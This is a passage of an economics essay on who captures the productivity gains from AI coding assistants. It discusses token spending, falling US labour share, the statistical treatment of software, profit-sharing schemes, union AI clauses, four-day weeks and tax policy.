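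Commits are an incomplete measure too. In 89% of their assessments of coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, such as research, planning or analysing data. A prototype that leads a firm to drop a bad idea could be worth far more than its tokens cost and never produce a commit. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug may use just as many tokens. Token use measures the employer's spending in both cases, so the employer needs other information to judge what it gained.

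The study covers only one company, JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, so some of the token use may have been product testing. JetBrains also set no spending targets. At firms that do, developers have a reason to waste tokens, so token use is probably even less closely linked to useful work. Agarwal and colleagues cite reports of employees inflating their usage. Amazon has since shut down a leaderboard, and Meta has told engineers that it won't use token counts to assess their impact.

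If developers meet a target for token use by running agents they don't need, the AI supplier earns more, which leaves less of the gain for everyone else.

### AI access as a form of pay

Some investors and recruiters now describe tokens as part of an engineer's pay. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calls them a fourth component after salary, bonus and stock, according to dev.ua. *1 in 5 dollars of engineer comp is now non-transferable compute* (Hugo, 2026) describes Tunguz's example of an engineer with a $375,000 salary and $100,000 in tokens, for a total of $475,000. But engineers usually can't sell the tokens or keep them after leaving the job.

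Tokens that a developer uses for the employer's work are more like a laptop than a salary. The employer buys them because they increase output, and it owns the resulting code. The developer benefits to the extent that the tokens make the work easier, help them learn useful skills or can be used for personal projects. The tokens save the developer time only if the employer doesn't raise its output target to match.

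Many developers nevertheless value AI coding tools highly. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports a survey in which developers said they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027. That choice was hypothetical, but METR's participants made a similar one in practice when they declined to work without AI for $50 an hour. Usage limits are a common irritation. Kilo cites a survey of more than 900 engineers in which about 30% reached one every month.

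Developers could choose unlimited AI access over a raise without thinking of AI as pay. If an employer expects twice as many pull requests, a developer with a small token budget may have to work late or risk losing the job. Unlimited access is then worth more than a raise because the developer needs it to keep up.

For a developer on $150,000, a 10% raise is $15,000 a year. An employer that spends the $15,000 on tokens instead has the same cost and probably gets more code. The money then goes to the AI supplier rather than the developer.

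## Have coding assistants lowered labour's share of national income?

Any effect of coding assistants on labour's share of national income is too small to see in the national figures. Labour's share of American income is close to a record low, but most of the fall came before coding assistants existed, and developers earn too little of the total to move it far. Software matters more because national accounts count it as an investment, and that choice may explain much of the long decline.

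### The American figures

The most widely quoted series of labour's share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and starts in 1947. It covers non-farm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households.

| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
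| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The small rise between the last two rows probably reflects a data revision rather than a recovery. The Bureau published the second-quarter figure of 52.8% in September. In November it gave 53.0% for the third quarter and called it the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards in between. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) also reports that unit labour costs, the pay that goes into each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. When those costs fall, labour's share can rise only if prices fall even faster.

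Revisions of a few tenths of a percentage point are common. In June, CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* put labour's share in early 2026 at 54.1%, but the Bureau later revised the figure down to 53.7%.

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By this measure, labour's share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. The measure includes government and counts none of self-employed people's earnings as labour income, so it isn't comparable with the 53.0%.

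Economists disagree about how far labour's share has fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the share of corporate income going to labour had fallen since 1975 in most of the countries they studied, including Germany, Japan and China. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, excluded housing and self-employment, which countries treat differently in their statistics. They still found a steep fall in the United States, but the share in the main European economies was roughly stable. European firms could buy the same computers and software as American ones, so if Gutiérrez and Piton are right, technology alone can't explain the American decline.

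### Most of the fall came too early

Labour's share of American national income fell by 10.9 percentage points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly 7 to 10 of those points were lost before GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021.

The recent part of the fall is harder to dismiss because it coincided with the spread of coding agents. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a speech that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave at Yale in November 2026. Barr said that the decline began in 2001, sped up after the pandemic and had been particularly steep over the past year.

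Productivity figures give little sign that AI was responsible. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1%, the same as its average annual growth since 1947. Growth in the current business cycle has been faster than the 1.5% average of the previous one, but the current cycle began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI could still have made up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

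Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly told Roytburg in September that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom (*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). The article attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms' caution about hiring after they had taken on too many people. Daco thinks labour's share could keep falling, even below 50%, if the gains stay concentrated in a few firms.

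The drop in the second quarter of 2026 had even less to do with productivity. Labour's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and output per hour combined. According to the Bureau's September figures for all businesses, hourly pay rose by 0.6% over the quarter, output per hour by 0.3% and the price of output by 1.8%. Those changes would reduce a share of 53.7% to 52.9%. With the same changes in pay and prices but no productivity growth, it would still have fallen to 53.1%, so about four-fifths of the drop came from prices rising faster than pay. Roytburg mentions inflation caused by oil prices that spring and summer, which would raise oil producers' profits long before it raised wages.

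AI could also lower labour's share without raising productivity, for instance if people who fear for their jobs stop asking for raises. But the payroll studies of developers and other exposed workers found only small differences in pay, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports Barr saying there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far.

### Cheaper machines

Karabarbounis and Neiman think that firms replaced people with computers and other equipment as these became cheaper. They attribute about half of the worldwide decline in labour's share of income to this substitution.

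The argument holds only if firms can fairly easily replace labour with capital. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour for every $40 on machines, and machines become 20% cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, close to Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate, the firm buys enough extra machines that its spending on them rises relative to wages, and labour's share drops from 60% to 58.7%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm buys only a few more machines, its spending on them falls relative to wages, and labour's share rises to 62.6%. Cheaper machines reduce labour's share only when the elasticity is above 1. Many other estimates are below 1, which implies that cheaper machines should have raised labour's share.

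Automation in the task model avoids this problem because a machine takes over a task completely, so labour's share falls whatever the elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement outpaced new tasks in the three decades before 2017, which supports that version. But they infer displacement mainly from changes in industries' labour shares, so their finding isn't fully independent evidence about why those shares fell.

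### Dominant firms and weaker bargaining power

The national share can also fall without any firm paying workers a smaller part of its income. Suppose firms with a labour share of 70% produce 70% of an industry's value added, and larger, more profitable firms with a labour share of 40% produce the rest. The industry's labour share is 61%. If the second group grows until it produces half of the value added, the industry's labour share falls to 55%.

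Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found in American census data from 1982 to 2012 that most of the decline in labour's share came from sales moving towards firms with low labour shares, while the typical firm's share hardly fell. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to have larger declines. The software industry suits firms with low labour shares because a company with a popular product can serve another million customers with few extra staff.

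In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue that workers lost pay they used to receive above what they could earn elsewhere. They estimate that this extra pay, which came from unions and from working for large or profitable firms, fell from about 12% of net value added in American non-financial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. Bivens and Zipperer also blame workers' loss of power for slow wage growth.

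If all employers had gained power over their staff, labour's share should have fallen at the typical firm too, but Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that it had not. However, large firms used to share the most with their workers, so they also had the most to take back. Both explanations could therefore be partly right, and it would be hard to tell them apart just from which firms had the biggest declines.

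Phillips quotes JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in non-financial corporations has been unusually high since the pandemic. If labour's share had fallen only because firms used more machines, we would not expect each dollar invested in machines to earn more than before. High returns fit better with employers or dominant firms having more power. They could also mean that firms own valuable assets missing from the capital statistics, such as brands or specialised know-how, which would inflate the measured return.

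### When software became an investment

Part of the decline may come from how statisticians classify spending. Until 1999, American statisticians treated most software in the national accounts as a running cost, like electricity. They now treat it as an investment, like a building, and since 2013 they have done the same with research and with original films, books and music. They also revised earlier years' figures to match.

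Suppose a bank's value added is $100 million under the old rules. It pays its staff $60 million, including $10 million to developers who write software for the bank's own use.

1. **Under the old rules,** nobody buys the software, so it adds nothing to value added. Labour's share is $60 million out of $100 million, or 60%.
2. **Under the new rules,** the bank has also produced an asset. Since it has no market price, statisticians value it at what it cost to make, $10 million, and value added becomes $110 million.
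3. **Pay is still $60 million.** The accounts assign the other $10 million to the bank's owners, and labour's share falls to 54.5%.

No money has changed hands. The result is similar if the bank buys its software from another firm, because the purchase no longer reduces the bank's value added.

Firms have spent a growing fraction of their income on software, so this change adds a downward slope to the series as well as lowering it. If the new rules add 1% to value added, a labour share of 60% becomes 59.4%, and if they add 5%, it becomes 57.1%. As the amount added by software and research grows from 1% to 5%, labour's share therefore falls by 2.3 points, even if it would have been constant under the old rules.

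In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng recalculated the American series back to 1929 and concluded that this treatment explains the entire decline. They found no long-run downward trend under the old rules. They also questioned the third step above. The accounts give owners all the income associated with the new asset, but some of it may belong to the people who created it. For example, a developer at a start-up may accept a low salary in return for stock that will pay off if the software succeeds.

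The decline in labour's share could be real even if Koh and colleagues' arithmetic is right. The bank's software will be useful for years, and the bank owns it, so the old rules understated both what the bank produced and what its owners had. On this view, labour's share fell because firms put more of their resources into assets that belong to shareholders. I think this is the stronger reading for anyone who cares about ownership, but it doesn't support the idea that employers cut anybody's pay.

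The effect on labour's share also depends on how quickly software goes out of date. If the bank has to spend $10 million every year just to replace old code, that spending doesn't make its owners richer. Subtracting $10 million of depreciation brings value added back to $100 million and labour's share back to 60%. After depreciation, software lowers the share only to the extent that firms build it faster than it becomes obsolete. The official share does not subtract depreciation, so it exaggerates how much of the extra income owners could spend.

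Barr accepted that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the decline, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Koh and colleagues' data also end before the steep fall of the past few years. Their explanation could account for that fall only if investment in software and research had grown fast enough. Prices also rose faster than pay in the second quarter of 2026, which was a separate cause.

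### How the accounts would record a coding assistant

Statisticians value software that firms write for themselves at cost, which hides some of the effect of coding assistants. Suppose the bank's developers use agents to write 25% more software for the same pay. The software's measured value rises only by the AI bill, which the bank also subtracts as a purchase, so value added stays at $110 million and labour's share at 54.5%. If the extra software is useful, the gain appears only later, when the bank sells more or cuts other costs.

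If the bank instead keeps the same amount of software and dismisses developers who earned $2 million, its pay bill falls to $58 million. The measured value of the software, leaving out the AI bill, falls to $8 million, even though the amount hasn't changed. Labour's share is then $58 million out of $108 million, or 53.7%. It would be 52.7% if statisticians still valued the software at $10 million, so the official figures could understate an employer's gain from replacing developers. This problem doesn't arise in the same way for software that a firm sells to customers, because that software has a market price.

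### Company stock and freelance income

American statistics generally count company stock as pay when an employee receives it outright or exercises an option to buy it. Suppose a developer receives shares worth $60,000, and they double in value over the next year. The original $60,000 counts as labour income, but the $60,000 gain isn't part of national income, because the accounts leave out changes in the price of assets people already own. So a rise in share prices caused by AI can make both developers and outside investors much richer without directly changing labour's share.

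Freelancers cause a different problem, since their earnings combine pay for their work with a return on their equipment and business. The Bureau assumes that their work earns the same per hour as that of employees in the same sector. If the average employee costs $50 an hour, and a freelance developer earns $200,000 for 2,000 hours, the Bureau counts $100,000 as labour income and the rest as income from capital, though most people would call nearly all of the $200,000 pay.

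Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the decline in the official labour share to how statisticians estimate self-employed people's pay. If developers who lose their jobs become well-paid freelancers, the official share could fall while their incomes stay the same.

### How much could developers move the national figure?

The United States had about 2.5 million software developers in February 2026. If each costs an employer $200,000 a year in salary, benefits and stock, which is probably too high, they receive $500 billion in total. GDP is about $33 trillion, and employees get 49.6% of national income, or roughly $16.4 trillion. Developers receive about 3% of that.

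The businesses in the Bureau's series produce 76% of GDP, or about $25 trillion, so one percentage point of labour's share is worth about $250 billion, half of developers' total pay. The whole decline since 2000 is worth about $2.7 trillion a year, more than five times developers' total pay.

The table starts from a labour share of 53.0% and assumes that all developers work in these businesses. It estimates the value of their output by assuming that their pay is 60% of the value added by software development, as at the ten-developer firm. It excludes AI bills.

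| What happens to developers | Effect on income | Change in labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| They produce 13.7% more for the same pay | Owners gain $114 billion | −0.2 points |
| They produce 25% more for the same pay | Owners gain $208 billion | −0.4 points |
| They take a 20% pay cut, and owners keep the money | $100 billion moves from developers to owners | −0.4 points |
| Half lose their jobs, find no other work, and owners keep their pay | $250 billion moves from developers to owners | −1.0 points |

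In the middle two cases, developers would lose heavily or miss out on large gains, but either case would change the national figure by no more than the Bureau's revision to the first quarter of 2026. Even the last case, which is far worse than anything in the employment data, would account for less than a tenth of the decline since 2000. A realistic change in how software firms share their gains would therefore be too small to detect in labour's share of national income.

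These estimates leave out the effects on everyone other than developers. Cheap software could help firms automate work in other occupations, whose workers receive about 97% of all employee pay. If AI allowed employers to keep an extra 2% of that pay, labour's share would fall by more than if every developer took a 50% pay cut. Spending on AI also moves income to the firms that supply models, chips and data centres, which may pay out a smaller share of it in wages.

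Barr is concerned with these wider effects. If AI companies keep competing, the technology could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as Reuters quotes the speech, and small businesses could use it to grow. If a few companies dominate the market instead, more of the gains would go to their owners and labour's share would continue to fall. Barr did not predict which will happen, but competition among suppliers would affect labour's share of national income much more than pay rises for developers would.

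## How can gains be shared inside the workplace?

A sharing scheme can make a large difference to the developers it covers even if it is too small to show up in national income. An employer can tie bonuses to profit, hand out company stock or shorten the working week without cutting pay. Unions can negotiate rules on how the employer uses AI. All four methods have been tried at technology companies, mostly to share gains that did not come from coding assistants.

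### Profit-sharing at the ten-developer firm

A profit-sharing scheme gives staff a fixed fraction of the firm's profit, or of its profit above some baseline:

bonus per person = staff's fraction × (profit − baseline) ÷ number of staff

When the ten-developer firm keeps everyone and sells 25% more software, its profit rises by $525,000. If staff get 30% of the profit above the old level, each developer receives $15,750, or 10.5% of salary.

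Suppose instead that customers don't want more software, so the firm dismisses two developers.

| | Ten developers sell more | Firm dismisses two |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $525,000 | $200,000 |
| Staff's 30% | $157,500 | $60,000 |
| Bonus for each remaining developer | $15,750 | $7,500 |
| Salaries lost | none | $300,000 |
| Owners keep | $367,500 | $140,000 |
| Labour share | 54.8% | 52.5% |

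In the second case, eight people get a 5% bonus because two colleagues lost their jobs, and developers as a group are $240,000 worse off. The scheme also gives the eight a reason to prefer dismissals to a shorter week, which would produce no extra profit and so no bonus. If the formula left out savings from dismissals, the owners would keep the whole $200,000, and the two who left would still need severance pay or a new job.

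Staff also share the cost of the tools. Every extra $10,000 the firm spends on AI takes $3,000 out of the bonus pool, whether or not the developers wanted the spending. If rivals adopt the same assistant and push prices down, the extra profit and the bonus both disappear, while a raise would usually stay.

### What compulsory profit-sharing did in France

French law has required larger firms to share profits since 1967. The formula is

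staff's pool = ½ × (wage bill ÷ value added) × (net income − 5% of book equity)

Net income is profit after tax, and book equity is roughly what the owners have put into the firm and left there. The owners therefore keep a 5% return before staff get anything. The term in the middle is close to the labour share, which makes the formula less generous when automation shifts income towards owners. At the ten-developer firm, staff would get 30% of the profit above the baseline before the assistant arrived, but only 24.8% afterwards. (The law doesn't actually cover firms that small.)

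In 1991 France lowered the size threshold for mandatory profit-sharing from 100 employees to 50. In *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023) compared firms with 55 to 85 employees, which the change affected, with smaller and larger firms that were mostly unaffected. In firms with enough profit to share, workers' share of value added rose by 1.8 percentage points. Owners paid for 77% of that, and the government paid for the rest through lower corporate tax receipts.

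The average employee's total pay rose by about 3.5%, but engineers, managers and executives gained nothing, because their base pay fell by as much as the bonus added. The researchers think minimum wages and collective agreements stopped employers from offsetting the bonus in this way for lower-paid staff. This is discouraging for developers, whose salaries are usually far above those minimums, so a $15,750 bonus could be cancelled out by $15,750 in missed raises. However, the data cover 1985 to 1997, and "engineers" includes many people who never wrote software.

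Profit-sharing had no measurable effect on productivity, and several of the measures rule out a change of more than 1%. Earlier studies of schemes that firms adopted voluntarily typically found gains of 3% to 5%, but firms that expect to benefit are the most likely to adopt a scheme. The incentive for any one person is also weak. A developer at the ten-developer firm whose idea adds $10,000 to profit gets $300 of it, and would get $3 if the firm had 1,000 staff.

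The bonuses made French workers' earnings only slightly more variable, because profitable firms tended to stay profitable. For the same reason, people at unprofitable firms keep missing out on them.

### Bonus disputes in South Korea

Unions at several large South Korean companies demanded fixed shares of profit in 2026. The chipmaker SK hynix had agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool. Nam's *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (2026) reports that the company expected a profit of 250 trillion won, which would give each of its roughly 35,000 employees about 700 million won (about $460,000).

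Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app, is closer to the firms that use coding assistants. Its union wanted 13% to 15% of operating profit, a larger share than at SK hynix, but estimated that this came to only about 10 million won ($6,560) per worker (The Investor's *Following Samsung, SK hynix deals, unions at major Korean firms push for*, 2026). These figures imply that SK hynix earns about 100 times as much profit per employee. The amount workers receive from profit sharing therefore depends much more on which company they work for than on the percentage in the formula.

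Kakao objected that the demand would be a heavy burden when it needed to invest in growth and raise shareholder value, according to Financial News (2026). In June, staff held a four-hour strike, the first at the company's headquarters. It caused no visible disruption because most of Kakao's services run with little human help. Lee and An (2026) report that the two sides settled in August on a 6.3% pay rise and a one-off payment of 3 million won, with no fixed share of profit.

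Samsung's chip workers had more bargaining power, because a strike could have disrupted the world's supply of memory chips. They won bonuses of about $370,000 each for some 78,000 people (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). A smaller union representing Samsung's consumer electronics staff went to court to try to block the deal because it favoured the chip division. The chipmakers' profits came from selling hardware for AI, not from using AI to work faster, but a software company that shares its gains by division could expect similar disputes.

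### Company stock

Stock gives employees part of the value of the whole company. The usual form is the restricted stock unit, a promise of a share that the employee receives after staying for a set time. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that fixed price.

Giving developers stock shares the gains from coding assistants unevenly because their employers differ so much. Suppose the ten-developer software firm and a large insurer each make an extra $525,000 in profit from ten developers who use an assistant. The software firm's profit rises by 52.5%, while the insurer's rises by only about 0.5% because it was already $100 million. If share prices rise in proportion to profit, a developer with $20,000 of stock gains $10,500 at the software firm and $105 at the insurer for the same work. Developers at hospitals,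 universities and government agencies gain nothing this way because their employers have no stock to give. Start-ups can give stock, but their staff may wait years before they can sell it.

Stock also ties a developer's savings to the company that already pays their salary. SK hynix's unions rejected a deal that would have paid 60% of the bonus in shares and accepted one that pays half in shares (Nam, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, 2026). On a bonus of 700 million won, a 40% fall in the share price before employees could sell would cost each one 140 million won under the final deal. Samsung is paying its special chip bonus in stock, and only if the division meets profit targets that run to 2035 (Miami Herald).

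Employers can also use stock to replace other pay. Kakao wanted to count 5 million won of stock per worker towards the bonus, while the union wanted the stock in addition to the bonus. A developer who loses their job usually forfeits any shares they haven't yet received, so stock helps least the people whom coding agents replace.

As with voluntary profit-sharing, the evidence that employee ownership raises output comes from firms that chose when to adopt it. Nimier-David and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Ouimet in which small American firms tended to become more productive after adopting employee stock ownership plans, but other changes at the same time could explain the improvement.

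### Union agreements on AI

A union can negotiate over AI directly, but few developers have one. Only 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations have union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

One of the largest recent agreements covers 1,900 people at Blizzard, a game developer that Microsoft owns, including engineers, artists and designers. Labor Notes' *Video Game Workers Win First Contract at Microsoft-Owned Blizzard* (2026) describes the terms. The company must discuss and bargain over the effects of AI on people's work. For 14 months after a layoff, workers have the right to return to a suitable vacancy, and for the first year the company can't replace them with contractors. Severance pay is four weeks plus one week for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks.

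Under that formula, a developer with five years' service and a salary of $150,000 would get 14 weeks' pay, or about $40,400. If the ten-developer firm had to pay this to both people it dismissed, its first-year saving would fall from $200,000 to about $119,000. Severance on this scale would help the people who lose their jobs, but the employer would still have plenty of financial reason to dismiss them.

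Most AI clauses in union contracts at technology companies concern notice and bargaining. Microsoft's contracts require it to tell the union when AI affects members' work (CWA's *It's in Your Contract*), and its subsidiary ZeniMax must negotiate before introducing new AI tools. An employer that must negotiate can still refuse the union's terms, but the requirement can affect what it does. At the news site Politico, reporters took management to arbitration over AI tools it had introduced without their union's permission, and management dismantled the tools.

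None of the reported terms gives staff a fixed share of the savings or earnings from AI, and none prevents large layoffs. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports that the same union has accused Microsoft of dismissing more than 400 unionised game workers without negotiating.

Staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter won a stronger union contract in November 2025, after a 42-day strike. The previous contract covered 59 people, including software engineers. Under the new one, Kickstarter can't replace roles with AI and must work with employees whose roles AI changes (BoardGameWire's *Kickstarter workers celebrate end to 42-day strike after securing four-day workweek*, 2025). The contract also sets a rising minimum salary, though Kickstarter said the great majority of staff already earned more, according to a repost of *Despite Crackdown on Activism,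 Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights*.

Three months later, Kickstarter dismissed four union members. One of them, Jason Featheringham, says the company gave his work on its design system to outside contractors who use AI. The union has filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes (Brooklyn Borough President, 2026). These are the union's allegations, and Featheringham says the company called the change a business decision. The dispute shows why a ban on replacement may be hard to enforce. An employer can reorganise a team, move work to contractors and change tools all at once, and somebody then has to establish which change ended the job.

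### A four-day week on full pay

The Kickstarter strike was also about working hours. Employees had worked a 32-hour, four-day week since 2022, and management wanted to keep the right to return to 40 hours. The new contract protects the shorter week, although Kickstarter can suspend it for a limited time if it gives notice and a justification.

Most trials of a four-day week use the "100-80-100" rule, under which workers get 100% of their pay for 80% of the hours in exchange for 100% of the output. To meet it, output per hour has to rise by 25%. Chen and Stratton estimated a 13.7% rise in finished work. If that reflects output per hour, a 40-hour week could shrink only to about 35 hours. If the firm also had to cover an AI bill of $10,000 per developer without cutting pay or profit, the week would be about 36.5 hours.

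Sixty-one companies and about 2,900 employees took part in the British pilot of the four-day week, which ran from June to December 2022. Afterwards, 56 of the companies said they would continue, including 18 that had already made the change permanent (World Economic Forum's *The world's biggest trial of the four day work week*, 2023). Revenue rose by 1.4% over the trial at the companies that reported it. Prices were rising quickly in Britain at the time, so these companies may have produced slightly less than before.

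In a larger study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries before and after a six-month trial with no pay cut. Before the trial, each organisation reorganised its work to be more efficient. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of ten (The Jerusalem Post). Burnout barely changed among 285 employees in a comparison group.

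The organisations volunteered, presumably in many cases because they expected a shorter week to suit them. The comparison group came from companies that had shown interest and then dropped out, as Fan told Gizmodo, and struggling or unusually busy companies would have had good reason to drop out. Employees who hoped to keep their day off also had a motive to report feeling better. Fan and colleagues say that they probably overestimate the effect (Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, 2026). They did not analyse company-wide productivity, so the study can't show whether it rose enough to offset the shorter hours.

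Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, supports a four-day week but says that "the math doesn't math", because people have to work very intensely to make up for the lost day (Lake, 2026, *Kickstarter's CEO stands by a 4-day workweek with a fully remote team*). The software company Formstack reported higher productivity and happiness in its pilot, but also a 27% rise in stress, and moved to half-days on Fridays instead. A shorter week can fail in this way whenever the employer limits hours but not the output target.

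None of these trials tested whether AI could make up for the lost working time, and the British one ended only weeks after ChatGPT came out. The link between AI and shorter hours is still mostly a prediction. For example, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, expects AI to bring a three-and-a-half-day week in 20 to 40 years.

Like Russell with his pin makers, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same total hours of work (Fortune, 2026). But the ten-developer firm makes $300,000 a year more by dismissing two people than by giving all ten a day off each week, so its owners have little reason to shorten the week unless doing so makes developers much easier to recruit and keep.

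### Who earned the gain?

Employers can argue that the gain is theirs because they bought the subscriptions, trained the staff, reorganised the work and took the risk that all this would bring no return. Pant (2026), in *Who keeps the AI dividend?*, takes this argument seriously but thinks it proves too much. Employers also paid for computers and spreadsheets, and nobody concludes that an analyst who is good with spreadsheets deserves no credit for the results.

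The owners' costs and risks are a better argument for a return on their investment than for keeping the whole gain. At the ten-developer firm, the $525,000 gain already accounts for the AI bill. Suppose training and disruption cost another $100,000, and the owners deserve a 20% return on their total spending of $200,000. That leaves $385,000. If half of all attempts to adopt AI fail and lose $200,000 each, each success has to cover one failure, which leaves $185,000. Even on these fairly generous assumptions, the owners could afford the 30% profit share, which costs $157,500.

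Pant, who runs a software company, bases the developers' case for a share of the gains on their judgement. He cites an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which GPT-4 improved the quality of work by 40% on tasks it was suited to. On a task that looked similar but was beyond it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without, so the tool was useful only if somebody knew when to trust it. At the firms in the Jellyfish data, people who already knew the code did most of the reviewing, which suggests that their knowledge also helps turn an agent's output into a working product.

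The extra $525,000 required both the assistant and the developers. Each side could claim all of it on the grounds that its contribution was necessary, so that argument can't settle how to divide the money. The French formula avoids this problem by giving owners a fixed return first and then dividing the rest by rule.

Being necessary doesn't guarantee good pay, because pay depends on how hard someone is to replace. Pant cites a finding that workers with AI skills earn 56% more than others, but that gap may partly reflect other scarce qualifications their jobs require. AI can also make people easier to replace. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gives the example of a junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of the hours they billed but might now bill more and accept 10%, "because if you demand anything more, there's AI" (Quartz, 2026).

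## What could taxes, transfers and public ownership redistribute?

A profit share or a shorter week helps only people who still work for a firm that gained. The ten-developer firm pays no bonus to the two developers it dismissed or the graduates it never hired, and a hospital that makes no profit has none to share with its developers. A government can help all of these people because it can tax one group and pay another.

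But when AI replaces people, the government may have less money to redistribute. Suppose the firm dismisses two developers and its profit rises by $200,000. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the government collects an extra $42,000. It also loses $90,000 in tax on the developers' $300,000 of salaries, at a combined rate of 30%. Leaving aside any tax on the AI supplier, the government is $48,000 worse off until the two find new jobs. If the firm instead keeps everybody and sells more software, its profit rises by $525,000 and the government gains $110,250.

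### Can redistribution leave everyone better off?

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, ask when a new technology can benefit everybody. If a government could move money at no cost, any technology that raised total income could do so, because the winners would gain more than the losers lost. Real taxes and transfers waste something, so the winners' gains have to be larger:

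winners' gains > losers' losses ÷ (1 − fraction wasted)

If the two dismissed developers find new jobs paying $120,000 each, together they lose $60,000 a year. If a quarter of the tax is wasted, the government has to take $80,000 from the owners to make up that loss. The owners are still $120,000 better off than before. But if the developers find no work, they lose $300,000 a year, which is more than the owners gained, so no tax on that gain could fully compensate them.

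Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish the return innovators earn on an invention from the windfall other people get when it changes wages and prices. If AI lowers developers' pay, for example, a firm that took no risk on AI also saves money. Taxing this windfall would discourage hardly any investment, though tax authorities would struggle to separate it from ordinary profit. Where governments can't compensate those who lose out, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest measures such as shorter patents, which let competitors pass the gains to customers sooner.

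### Taxes on profit and capital income

Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% would take another $36,750 of the ten-developer firm's $525,000 gain. The owners would pay first, but if higher taxes led firms to invest less, workers would bear part of the cost through lower pay. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) cites an estimate from American counties that workers bear 35% of the cost. Their share may be lower for a national tax, since it is harder for firms to move to another country than to another county.

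A profit tax also misses gains that owners haven't yet turned into income. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $100 million. The founder owes no American income tax on the gain until selling, and if the founder dies first, the heirs can sell at that price without paying income tax on the $99 million. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, wants to tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Such a tax would require valuing private companies, and some owners would have to sell shares to pay it.

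In April 2026, OpenAI proposed higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and new "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026).

### How the United States taxes labour and software

An American employer owes $11,475 in Social Security and Medicare tax on a salary of $150,000. An employer that spends $150,000 on AI tokens owes no such tax. Employers can deduct both costs from their taxable profit.

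Counting all the main taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

Suppose an AI supplier buys $100 million of servers and deducts the whole cost immediately, which saves it $21 million in tax that year. The government in effect pays 21% of the cost and later takes 21% of the return, so the tax doesn't discourage a project that would just break even without it. If the supplier borrows the money and deducts the interest as well, it may even receive a net subsidy.

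The 2017 reform let firms immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment from 2018 to 2022. The share they could deduct immediately then fell in steps to 40% in early 2025, but in July 2025 Congress permanently restored it to 100%. The same law restored immediate deduction for software development. The effective tax rate on equipment is therefore probably close to 5% again. A software firm that rents its AI benefits from this tax break only if the supplier passes it on.

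The best tax rates depend on how much workers and investors respond to them. Acemoglu and colleagues think that both respond about equally, but that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low. They conclude that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points.

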